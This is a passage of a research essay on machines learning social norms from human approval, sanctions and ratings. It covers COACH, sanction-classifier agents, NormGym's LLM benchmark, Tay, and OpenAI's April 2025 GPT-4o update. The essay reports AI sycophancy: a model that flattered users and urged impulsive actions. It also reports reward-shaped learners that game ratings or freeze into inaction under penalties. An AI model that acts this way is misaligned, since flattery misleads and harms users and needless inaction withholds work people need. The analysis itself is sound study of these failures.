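$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value the learner can expect in state $s$ if it follows its current policy. If barging in is worth 0, stopping outside 0.5, and knocking 1, then stopping has an advantage of 0.5 for a robot that always barges in. Once the robot always knocks, stopping has an advantage of −0.5 and knocking an advantage of 0. The teacher can therefore praise the robot early on for stopping and later criticise it for the same thing without contradicting herself.

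The learner uses each score $f$ directly to change the parameters $\theta$ of its policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the change. In the corridor, both scores make the robot more likely to move towards the patient's room.

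The robot has to match each score to the action it was meant for, and people take time to react. The original work allowed for a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied COACH to neural networks, found that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers. A designer therefore has to set the delay for each task. With the wrong setting, a robot may treat a complaint about its entrance as a complaint about its knock.

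Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH theoretically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They found that it can behave sub-optimally with feedback on the policy, the reward or the advantage, including the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH, and proved that this variant converges in all three cases.

Human feedback doesn't quite match the advantage either. When a dog already takes the best step every time, that step has an advantage of 0, but Ho and colleagues' participants still gave it feedback of about 0.43. This mismatch does little harm, since praise barely changes the probability of an action that the learner almost always takes. Praising steps in both directions is a more serious problem, because COACH will reinforce whichever one the robot takes.

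### Teachers who disagree or make mistakes

Teaching a robot in simulation keeps it from doing harm while it learns. Simulation also solves the problem of rare reprimands if teachers respond to everything the robot proposes.

But the robot still depends on what its teachers believe, and they may disagree. Suppose 60% of nurses think a robot should knock and enter, and 40% think it should wait for an answer. If they teach by instruction, the formula from the Brown work favours the probability $p$ of entering that maximises

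$$0.6 \log p + 0.4 \log (1-p),$$

which is $p = 0.6$. The robot enters on 60% of its visits and waits on the rest, which no nurse taught it to do. If the same nurses score its actions with +1 or −1, entering gets 0.2 on average and waiting gets −0.2. The robot then learns to enter almost every time. So the same disagreement leads to different behaviour, depending on how people express it.

In both cases, the robot does not learn that the nurses are divided. A single reward function combines how many people hold a norm with how strongly they demand it, so it can't distinguish a rule that everyone mildly supports from one that a majority insists on and a minority rejects.

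Malle, Rosen and colleagues suggest that the robot could compare the feedback of all its teachers, point out inconsistencies, and ask for clarification. This is easier in a game than on a ward, where a nurse caring for a patient may not want to discuss the matter. Hsiung and colleagues also mention asking people to resolve such disagreements, but leave this to future work. Clarification may be needed most for prohibitions. When Malle, Rosen and colleagues asked 100 people whether various norms applied to a scene, the participants recognised its prescriptions almost unanimously but its prohibitions less reliably.

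Teachers can also be wrong or inefficient. Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach a concept to a robot and found that, without guidance, they taught less well than an ideal teacher. They taught much faster with an optimal strategy, though parts of it were not intuitive. Training teachers could therefore save time, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about the norm. If a teacher wrongly thinks that close relatives may always hear a diagnosis, she will approve the disclosure in the game. The robot will learn this rule without harming anyone in the simulation, but could later harm a real patient by telling a daughter who wasn't supposed to know.

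## Simulated communities that punish rule-breaking

A robot that learns a norm from one nurse also learns her mistakes about it. It could instead watch how a whole community responds when someone breaks a rule. Researchers have studied this in simulated communities with no assigned teacher. The residents pursue their own goals and penalise violations, and a learner has to work out what they object to.

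### Predicting what the group disapproves of

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated communities in which every agent learns from scratch and nobody sets the norms in advance. The agents move around a grid and can "zap" each other with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

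Every zap is public. So is every occasion on which an agent had someone in range and didn't zap, which counts as approval. Each agent uses this shared record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes the scene $o$ just before a possible zap and estimates the probability $\Psi(o)$ that the group would disapprove. The agent then receives an extra reward on top of what it earns in the game:

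$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(o) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a bonus for disapproving where it expects the group to disapprove, and a penalty for disapproving anywhere else. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

This formula rewards enforcement, and agents still learn to comply only because others zap them. But when all agents earn a bonus for zapping in the same situations, the zaps become more consistent and so easier to learn from. The classifier also gives each agent an estimate of what the community objects to, separate from its estimate of what earns reward. The robot in the ice-cream queue had no such separate estimate.

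### Two games and a norm nobody preferred

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, agents eat berries of three colours and can replant a patch in another colour. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so everyone gains if the group settles on a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green, and any agent can save time by leaving the planting to others. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and an agent that has just been eating may turn grey, so others can easily see who is slacking.

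Groups with the classifier did better than groups of otherwise similar agents without it. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the patches on average, and total reward rose even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The number of zaps hardly changed in the berry game and went up in the pollution game, so the gains must have come from changes in whom agents punished and when, rather than from less punishment.

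Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If a group happens to plant a lot of blue early and zaps agents that do something else, the classifiers learn to predict those zaps, the bonus encourages more zapping, and blue becomes the norm. A learner that copies a community's sanctions will also copy norms that serve nobody. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could settle on deeply unfair norms in the same way.

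They also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued in the pollution game, rewards rose sharply and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possible explanation is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifier gets no more examples of it and gradually loses the ability to classify it as wrong. Cobot's designers faced a similar problem, since silence can mean that everyone is complying. Freezing the classifier prevents this loss, but it also keeps the classifier from adapting when the community's norms change.

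In another variation, each agent learned only from the sanctions it observed directly. This worked better than no classifier but less well than a fully public record. A robot in a café is probably closer to this case, since cafés don't keep records of reprimands.

### Rare reprimands in a shared record

Zaps are much rarer than occasions when nobody zaps, so Vinitsky and colleagues average the classifier's errors separately over the two kinds of event and weight the two averages equally. In the ideal case, the classifier's estimate then exceeds 0.5 whenever a behaviour attracts more disapproval than average, even if bystanders usually let it go unpunished.

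Suppose such a classifier observes 1,000 customers at the ice-cream stand, of whom 100 cut in and 900 wait. People reprimand 15 of those who cut in and, through misunderstandings, 9 of those who wait. Cutting accounts for 15 of the 24 reprimands (62.5%) but for only 85 of the 976 occasions without one (8.7%), so

$$\Psi(\text{cut}) = \frac{0.625}{0.625 + 0.087} \approx 0.88.$$

At this reprimand rate, the earlier robot learned to cut in because it lost 2 points only when somebody complained. A designer could instead deduct 2 points multiplied by the classifier's estimate. Cutting would then be worth $1 - 2 \times 0.88 = -0.76$, and waiting, with an estimate of about 0.29, would be worth about 0.02. The robot would queue, and it could learn to do so from other people's reprimands before cutting in front of anyone.

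Vinitsky and colleagues didn't use their classifier in this way, and doing so would cause other mistakes. The average rate of disapproval is only 2.4%, so an act can exceed it even if people rarely disapprove. If customers snap at 4% of parents with noisy children, the estimate for bringing a noisy child also passes 0.5, and the robot might conclude that children shouldn't be at the stand.

### Practice on pointless rules

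The agents in the berry game had to develop their own norms. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) supplied the norms and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them.

The agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. There are 24 kinds of berry, each with its own colour, and one is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry the agent eats earns 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to learn from experience which kind is poisonous.

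A taboo can help agents learn to avoid a poisonous berry. In one version of the game, an agent that eats the berry immediately appears to the others in a different colour. Anyone who then hits it with a punishing beam gains 15 points overall, while the offender loses 35. An agent that hits an innocent one loses 20 points, and the victim loses 35. Because the punishment comes soon after eating the berry, the offender can learn to avoid the berry without discovering that it is poisonous. Köster and colleagues compare this to a Latin American custom of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. Ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but people who follow the custom generally can't explain it except as tradition.

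In a third version, the group also had a taboo on a second berry that was harmless. Agents gave up good food and lost points enforcing this "silly rule", but they learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more stably than agents without it, and they did better overall in the middle stages of training.

The silly rule helps because enforcement takes practice. An agent has to learn to recognise an offender, get close enough, aim, and leave innocent agents alone. It loses 20 points each time it fires and gains 35 if the target is guilty, so it benefits on average only if more than four in seven of its targets are guilty. If agents begin by eating all 24 kinds of berry equally often, one berry in 24 produces an offender under the single taboo and one in 12 under both. The silly rule therefore doubles the opportunities to practise, and both rules require the same skill. Once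 the agents punish reliably, they also protect each other from the poison.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) reach the same general conclusion in the later journal article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

This suggests that a robot among people should start with norms that matter little. A robot that has learned from a hundred trivial corrections what disapproval looks like might need fewer corrections on serious matters. The experiment doesn't test this, however, because its agents were practising how to punish each other with a beam whose effects never varied. NormGym comes closer to testing it, since all of its norms are silly rules.

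### A newcomer with 200 steps

In NormGym, Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a café with six to ten agents in total. Each agent wears a shirt in one of three colours, which mark social groups. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and can move in four directions or wait. When any agent breaks the hidden norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step. At least one resident ignores the norm, so the newcomer always has something to learn from.

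Its reward at each step fills in the numbers in the earlier formula:

$$r = 10\,g - 0.1 - 5\,c - 20\,\omega$$

Here $g$ is 1 when the newcomer completes a goal, $c$ is 1 when it causes a collision, and $\omega$ is 1 when it breaks the norm. With these rewards, a newcomer that knows the norm always does better by following it, so it doesn't face the temptation that the robot in the queue did. A direct route of 20 steps with one violation earns $20 - 2 - 20 = -2$, while a detour that takes all 100 steps of a test episode but breaks no rule still earns 10.

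The 50 norms fall into four families:

- 12 access norms limit where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- 11 procedure norms limit how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter.
- 11 allocation norms govern shared resources. In one of them, the colour of an agent's shirt determines where it may sit.

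These families require the newcomer to notice different things. For an access norm, it only needs to look at where an agent went. For a procedure norm, it may have to count turns or remember earlier moves, and for a queue, it has to keep track of everyone's place.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. If it is a language model, it also writes down after each decision what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It can't change its last written guess once the test begins. Three test episodes take place in the same café and three in a building with a different layout, such as a library or a pharmacy. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't pass by happening to take the obvious path.

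### How often newcomers got it right

The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the newcomer completed both goals without a violation. The figures for the four families come from the familiar café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
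| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human performance per norm (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Opus 5 scored 95.7% for completing its goals, so most of its failures were violations along the way. The small drop on new layouts is encouraging because it suggests that the stronger models had written down a rule they could apply elsewhere, not just a safe route through one café.

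The human figure counts only the best performance on each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the tasks. Fifty people each attempted two norms out of a random selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every participant had the same 41% chance of passing, the best of four would pass about $1 - 0.59^4 \approx 88\%$ of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a typical participant who does worse than Opus 5 or one who does much better.

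Li and colleagues also checked whether success came from copying the other agents, which would not distinguish norms from habits. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the residents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a certain door. In one case it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door.

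### What the penalties taught

The ordinary reinforcement learners did much worse than the best language models, despite a million steps of training on each norm. Li and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, and tested a simple network and a convolutional network, which processes the map like an image. Neither passed more than 12.7% of the tests in the familiar café or 2.0% on new layouts.

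These learners also rarely reached their goals. The researchers therefore trained them again without the penalties for violations and collisions, and a third time with the penalties plus extra reward for every step towards the goal. Under "Task success" in the table, an episode in which the learner completed one of its two goals counts as half a success.

| Network and reward | Task success (%) | Both goals, no violation (%) |
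|---|---|---|
| Simple, no penalties | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| Simple, penalties | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Simple, penalties and reward for progress | 39.0 | 8.7 |
| Convolutional, no penalties | 98.3 | 8.7 |
| Convolutional, penalties | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Convolutional, penalties and reward for progress | 54.7 | 7.3 |

The penalties nearly stopped the learners from doing their job and made them only slightly better at doing it without breaking a rule. In the tests, the penalised learners chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time.

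Under this reward formula, waiting can look better than moving. A learner that stands still for 100 steps loses 10 points. One that reaches both goals in 20 steps earns 18 points, minus 20 for each violation. It therefore finishes at −2 with one violation, still better than standing still, but at −22 with two. If the rule is to move only on even-numbered turns, a learner that doesn't know this will break it about ten times in 20 moves and finish at −182. Until it discovers the pattern, it does best to stay where it is, but by mostly standing still it gathers little evidence about which moves are safe.

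In the queue example, a higher penalty helped because the robot could only cut in or wait its turn. The NormGym learner can also give up, and a heavy penalty makes that option more attractive too. The learner can tell from the penalty that a move was wrong, but not why, so it may end up avoiding moves in general. A care robot trained this way might stop blocking residents in the corridor only because it no longer leaves its charging station.

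The reward for progress got the learners moving again but didn't consistently improve their compliance, so a lack of incentive was only part of the problem. These results call for caution because Li and colleagues removed both penalties together, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the waiting was due to the collision penalty. They also trained each design only once for each combination of norm and reward type.

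Even a successful result would have needed a huge number of trials. The greeting robot Pepper took about 1,000 steps a day among passers-by. At that pace, learning one norm over a million steps would take almost three years.

### Learning from other people's violations

The 2019 argument allows for a robot learning a prohibition by seeing someone else violate it, which adds no harm because the violation happens anyway. In the earlier calculation, a robot had to commit 4,800 violations to learn 400 prohibitions. If it witnessed ten violations by other people for each one it committed, and learned equally well from all of them, it would have to commit only about 440.

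This is why it matters so much that NormGym's language models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from compliance. To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every written guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. (Thirty people checked a sample of these ratings and agreed with about 70% of them.)

In the episode with 173 ignored counterexamples, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another social group. From step 40 to step 96, other agents kept doing so and never received a red X. A single such move should have been enough to refute the belief, since NormGym's residents sanction every violation. Even if they had been as lenient as the bystanders in the Cologne littering study, who reprimanded 14.6% of offenders, the probability of 173 violations in a row without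 a reaction would be

$$0.854^{173} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-12},$$

or about one in 700 billion.

This kind of evidence is particularly valuable for unlearning norms that don't exist. Nobody reprimands a newcomer for obeying an imaginary rule, so it has little reason to drop the rule until it notices that other people regularly break it without consequences. The models' final guesses contained many imaginary rules. Of the separate rules that Opus 5 wrote down, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% just repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but added a rule about which way to leave and several areas to avoid. A care robot with such beliefs wouldn't offend anyone, but it might needlessly stay out of much of the common room.

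The stronger models also did most of their learning in the first 50 steps. After that, the accuracy of their guesses barely changed, even though violations continued to provide new evidence.

Part of the gap between a model's own violations and other agents' may come from how Li and colleagues presented the evidence. The prompt describes a sanction against the newcomer in words but shows sanctions against others as marks in the picture. The model's record of the last ten steps also notes whether the newcomer received a sanction, and its own earlier violations can stay in memory longer. A fairer comparison would describe everyone's sanctions the same way. The difference in presentation can't easily explain the 173 moves, though, because the record included the other agents' positions, and the last few steps alone would have contradicted the belief.

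### An attempt to train the skill

Li and colleagues then tried to teach a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to infer norms in general. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, one family at a time. In one exercise, the model read the history of an episode and chose the right norm from a list. In a second, it picked a permitted action, and in a third, it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth exercise combined the second and third.

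The untrained model passed none of the tests. After training on the combined exercise, it passed 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes if each norm had the usual three. The others reached 3.9% at most.

Training the model to judge whether other agents' moves were violations raised its accuracy from 53.4%, close to chance, to 79.9% on norms it had never seen. But this didn't help it find the norm and complete its own task when it entered the café as a newcomer, and it still passed no tests there. After each kind of training, the model's written guesses still barely changed in response to what other agents did.

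These results are weak evidence against the hope that practice on trivial norms will prepare a machine for other norms. The model was small, the training was short, and there were only seven episodes. A larger model might benefit more from the same exercises.

### Sanctions as information

The reward in NormGym and the zaps in the berry game both represent a sanction as a loss to the offender. Leibo and colleagues think this leaves out most of what a sanction does. Four of them helped develop the zapping agents, so they are partly criticising their own earlier work.

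In their theory, people mostly act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and they answer from memory and culture, much as a language model continues a text. A sanction adds to what they can draw on. Simplifying the formal definition a little, a person is sensitive to a sanction if remembering that someone received it for action $a$ makes the person less likely to take that action:

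$$P(a \mid \text{context, memory of the sanction}) < P(a \mid \text{context})$$

A person can remember a sanction against a stranger without losing anything themselves. NormGym's Q-learners could also see sanctions against other agents, but only sanctions against themselves affected their reward, so their training gave them no direct reason to treat a neighbour's penalty as a warning.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that people have to learn what counts as disapproval. Some sanctions, such as shunning someone, may work almost everywhere, but a rude hand gesture works only where people recognise it. A designer who gives every red X a value of −20 has done this part of the learning for the machine. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise assume that all agents know which events are sanctions, although they point out that real drivers honk both to scold and to warn. *Individuals adapt how they punish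 social norm violations through social observation* calls the conventions for responding to violations "metanorms" and notes that they differ substantially between societies. A robot that learned to recognise disapproval by a raised voice in one country might fail to notice disapproval in another.

Some evidence from people suggests that the message sent with a punishment matters in addition to the loss it imposes. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together in a game where players could contribute to a common good, and found that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal about the norm.

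Another objection is that a theory based on reward needs someone to decide how much a sanction reduces the reward. Leibo and colleagues complain that small changes to this number can reverse the outcome and that little evidence exists to guide the choice. For example, the size of the penalty could determine whether the robot in the queue cut in or waited.

NormGym's results only partly fit this theory. Language models, which can read a sanction as information, did far better than learners that had only the numbers. But the theory, which uses language models to represent people, also predicts that newcomers will adopt a community's norms by observing its sanctions. In NormGym, the best language model succeeded about half the time and learned mostly from its own penalties. Leibo and colleagues could reply that their theory describes adults who already know their culture, whereas NormGym deliberately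 uses rules that no culture has. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting how a machine will cope with unfamiliar customs.

The objection also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. A machine can learn from everyone's sanctions what a community disapproves of, as the agents with classifiers do, and still use rewards to decide how to act. The objection applies most directly to a machine that learns about norms only from its own losses.

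### What the simulated café leaves out

Li and colleagues list several ways in which NormGym is simpler than real life. The norm never changes during an episode, and every sanction is public and immediate. The residents follow scripts, and they never overlook a violation or punish an innocent agent.

Most of this makes the newcomer's task easier than it would be in a real café, where a frown may come a minute late or only after the newcomer has left, and several norms apply at once. A model that failed to draw the right conclusion from 173 clear cases would probably do worse with ambiguous ones. Learning among real people would also be harder because, unlike the scripted residents, they can get used to a newcomer's bad behaviour, grow afraid to object, or stop coming to the café.

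In other respects NormGym is harder than real life. Its norms are arbitrary, so a language model can't use what it already knows, which would cover most situations in an ordinary café. The success rate of 55.3% is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5 would behave in a familiar setting, and better evidence of how it would handle the few local rules that no outsider could guess, such as which armchair in a care home belongs to whom. Many human newcomers would ask someone about such a rule, but NormGym's five actions don't allow that.

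## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

The newcomers in NormGym couldn't ask anybody about a rule, but chatbots talk with people all day, and people often tell them when a reply is wrong. Companies therefore have far more social feedback to train on than Cobot's designers had, though using it badly could also upset far more people.

### Tay and hostile teachers

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it about 16 hours later, after it posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. The usual explanation, that hostile users taught it to do this, may well be true, but Microsoft disclosed very little about how Tay learned.

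Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Tay's official site, where Microsoft said that Tay's main source was anonymised public data and that it also used material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. These statements could describe either a program that retrained on everyone's messages or one that only remembered what each user had told it. Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised without explaining what the oversight was.

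BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes Tay as absorbing hate speech through its learning process. But many of the worst examples came from a "repeat after me" game in which Tay posted whatever a user dictated, which requires no learning. The game doesn't explain everything, though, since Tay also denied the Holocaust in reply to an ordinary question.

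The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, treats as fact that users coordinated to poison Tay's training data. Microsoft helped publish the catalogue, as it announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), so the claim carries some weight. However, the entry cites only the 2016 apology and a magazine article, so it adds no technical evidence.

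None of these accounts describes Tay as learning from rewards, so we can learn little from Tay about approval and disapproval in particular. But the case does support Malle and colleagues' condition that a machine's teachers be trustworthy.

### How an update to ChatGPT came to flatter people

Well-meaning users can also teach a chatbot badly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

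OpenAI first trains such a model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets scores from several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets.

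The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

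An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users score the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the designers weight both signals equally, the frank reply has the higher average reward, 0.65 against 0.6. A second change then helps the model tailor its flattery to the particular user, which raises the users' score for the flattering reply to 1.0 and its average reward to 0.7, above that of the frank reply.

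| Training | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Users' ratings added | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| More personal flattery, primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both changes | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply beats the frank one only after both changes, so a company that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong.

### From good test results to a rollback

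Before the release, OpenAI tested the updated model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

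It therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease, and it chose the numbers. The rest happened within a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early usage and feedback, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.
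- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly by them. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, we would expect it to do well on this test. The testers were using a different standard, so their unease deserved more attention, even though it was vague.

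### Why approval can differ from appropriateness

A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one reply. That reply can still break a community's norms, even if every user rates honestly.

In a private chat, the only person who can complain about a reply is often the one it was meant to please. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and asks ChatGPT who was right. If the reply sides entirely with him, he gives it a thumbs-up, and his sister, who would object, never sees it. By contrast, when a robot cuts in line at an ice-cream stand, the people who lose their place are there to complain.

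People also rate a reply within moments, while its effects may take months to appear. A user whom the chatbot encouraged to quit his job may regret quitting long after he rated the reply.

People can also want something for themselves that they wouldn't accept as a general rule. Suppose 90% of users like a flattering reply to their own business plan, and 90% of the same users think chatbots should tell people the truth about their plans. These results are consistent, because liking a reply is different from thinking chatbots should give it. Collecting another million ratings would measure more precisely how many users like flattery, but not what they think chatbots should do.

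A separate policy for each user, as Cobot had, wouldn't have solved this problem, because a chatbot could still flatter a user into a bad decision. Separate policies keep one user's preference, such as User M's for roll calls, from affecting other people.

I wouldn't treat the case as proof that the public considers flattery inappropriate. OpenAI says the update violated the company's own Model Spec, and the testers were insiders who knew that document well. But while users' reactions had helped cause the problem, their feedback after the release also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update.

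On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to announce even subtle updates and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. Using volunteers comes closer to the consent discussed earlier, although people who volunteer may not be typical users.

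These measures mostly concern how OpenAI checks a model after training it. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and it probably shouldn't stop, because a thumbs-down often points to a real fault.

### A model of biased evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical description of what can go wrong when people's ratings are biased in the same direction. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has a true reward $R^*(s,a)$ that the learner never sees. It sees only the ratings of several evaluators, and evaluator $m$ gives

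$$r^{(m)} = R^*(s,a) + b_m(s,a) + \epsilon^{(m)}.$$

Here $\epsilon^{(m)}$ is random noise, and $b_m$ is a bias that pushes the evaluator's ratings in a consistent direction. Averaging over enough evaluators removes the noise but not a bias they share.

Suppose a frank reply is truly worth 1 point and a flattering reply 0. One evaluator in five is unbiased, and the other four add 2 points to any flattering reply. The average rating is 1 for the frank reply and $(0 + 4 \times 2)/5 = 1.6$ for the flattering one. With 5,000 evaluators in the same proportions, the averages would be the same, and the learner would wrongly become more confident that the flattering reply is better.

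Ghasemi and Crowley call this separation between what the learner pursues and what is truly valuable "objective decoupling". They measure its cost by the regret, which is the total true reward that a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between the best action and the one with the highest ratings, then a learner that is good at finding the highest ratings has a regret after $T$ actions of at least

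$$T\Delta - O\big(\sqrt{T \ln T}\big).$$

In the example, $\Delta = 1$, so after 10,000 replies the first term is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ is about 300. The loss therefore keeps growing at nearly the full rate, and a learner that found the highest-rated reply faster would lose more.

### Judging the evaluators

Their remedy is to check the evaluators occasionally against a trusted signal $z$, such as a safety rule or a known fact. The signal is too sparse to teach the learner what to do, but it can show whose ratings deserve trust. The method works as follows:

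1. Every evaluator starts with the same weight $w_m$.
2. At random moments, the learner compares each evaluator's rating with $z$ and multiplies the evaluator's weight by $e^{-\eta |r^{(m)} - z|}$. The larger the error, the more weight the evaluator loses.
3. The learner rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the ratings as its reward.

In the example, let $\eta = 0.5$ and let each check show that a flattering reply is worth 0. The unbiased evaluator loses no weight, while each biased one keeps about 37% of its weight per check. After one check, the biased group's share of the total weight has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the learner still values the flattering reply at 1.19 and ranks it above the frank one. After two checks, the group's share is 35% and the flattering reply's estimated value is 0.70, so the learner ranks the frank reply higher.

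Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in simulations where 80% of the evaluators were biased. In one, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid had to reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava worth −50. The biased evaluators gave 10 points for a worthless "candy" square. Agents that used the average or median rating went for the candy, while the agent that checked its evaluators learned to avoid it and reach the goal. In another, biased evaluators penalised a hopping robot for moving, and only the agent that checked its evaluators learned to hop.

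They also tried Dawid-Skene, an established method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from how well that evaluator agrees with the others. It did well when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed at 60%, because agreeing with the biased majority then made an evaluator look reliable.

These results are useful, but they depend heavily on what the checks cover. The proof assumes that unbiased evaluators agree with the trusted signal more closely than biased ones do. In the grid, the check covered only the lava, and it exposed the biased evaluators because they also rated the lava at −1. If they had rated the lava honestly, they would have passed every check and kept praising the candy.

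I suspect ChatGPT's users are more like these imaginary evaluators. The same person may rate a wrong calculation fairly and overrate praise for their own poem. Checking their ratings against known facts wouldn't reveal the bias. The trusted signal would have to include cases where flattery is possible, so somebody would already need to know the appropriate reply in at least a few of them. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the reliance on hand-designed rules the main limitation of their method.

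Lava is dangerous whatever the evaluators think, but a norm exists partly because people demand it. If 80% of a community insist on a norm and a learner discounts their feedback because it contradicts the designer's rules, the learner replaces the community's norm with the designer's. Discounting feedback this way makes more sense for thumbs ratings, which measure what people enjoy rather than what they demand.

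OpenAI's expert testers were something like a trusted signal, since they judged a small number of conversations by a different standard. Before the April release, the company put users' ratings ahead of the testers' judgments. It has promised to block releases on qualitative grounds, which gives the testers a veto. This is a cruder solution than adjusting weights, but it doesn't require anyone to turn a judgment like "slightly off" into a number.

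### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs rating is evaluative feedback and contains very little information. People say much more in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied these messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort users' messages and found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and included some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, which fits Malle and colleagues' observation that people seldom praise others for doing what they should.

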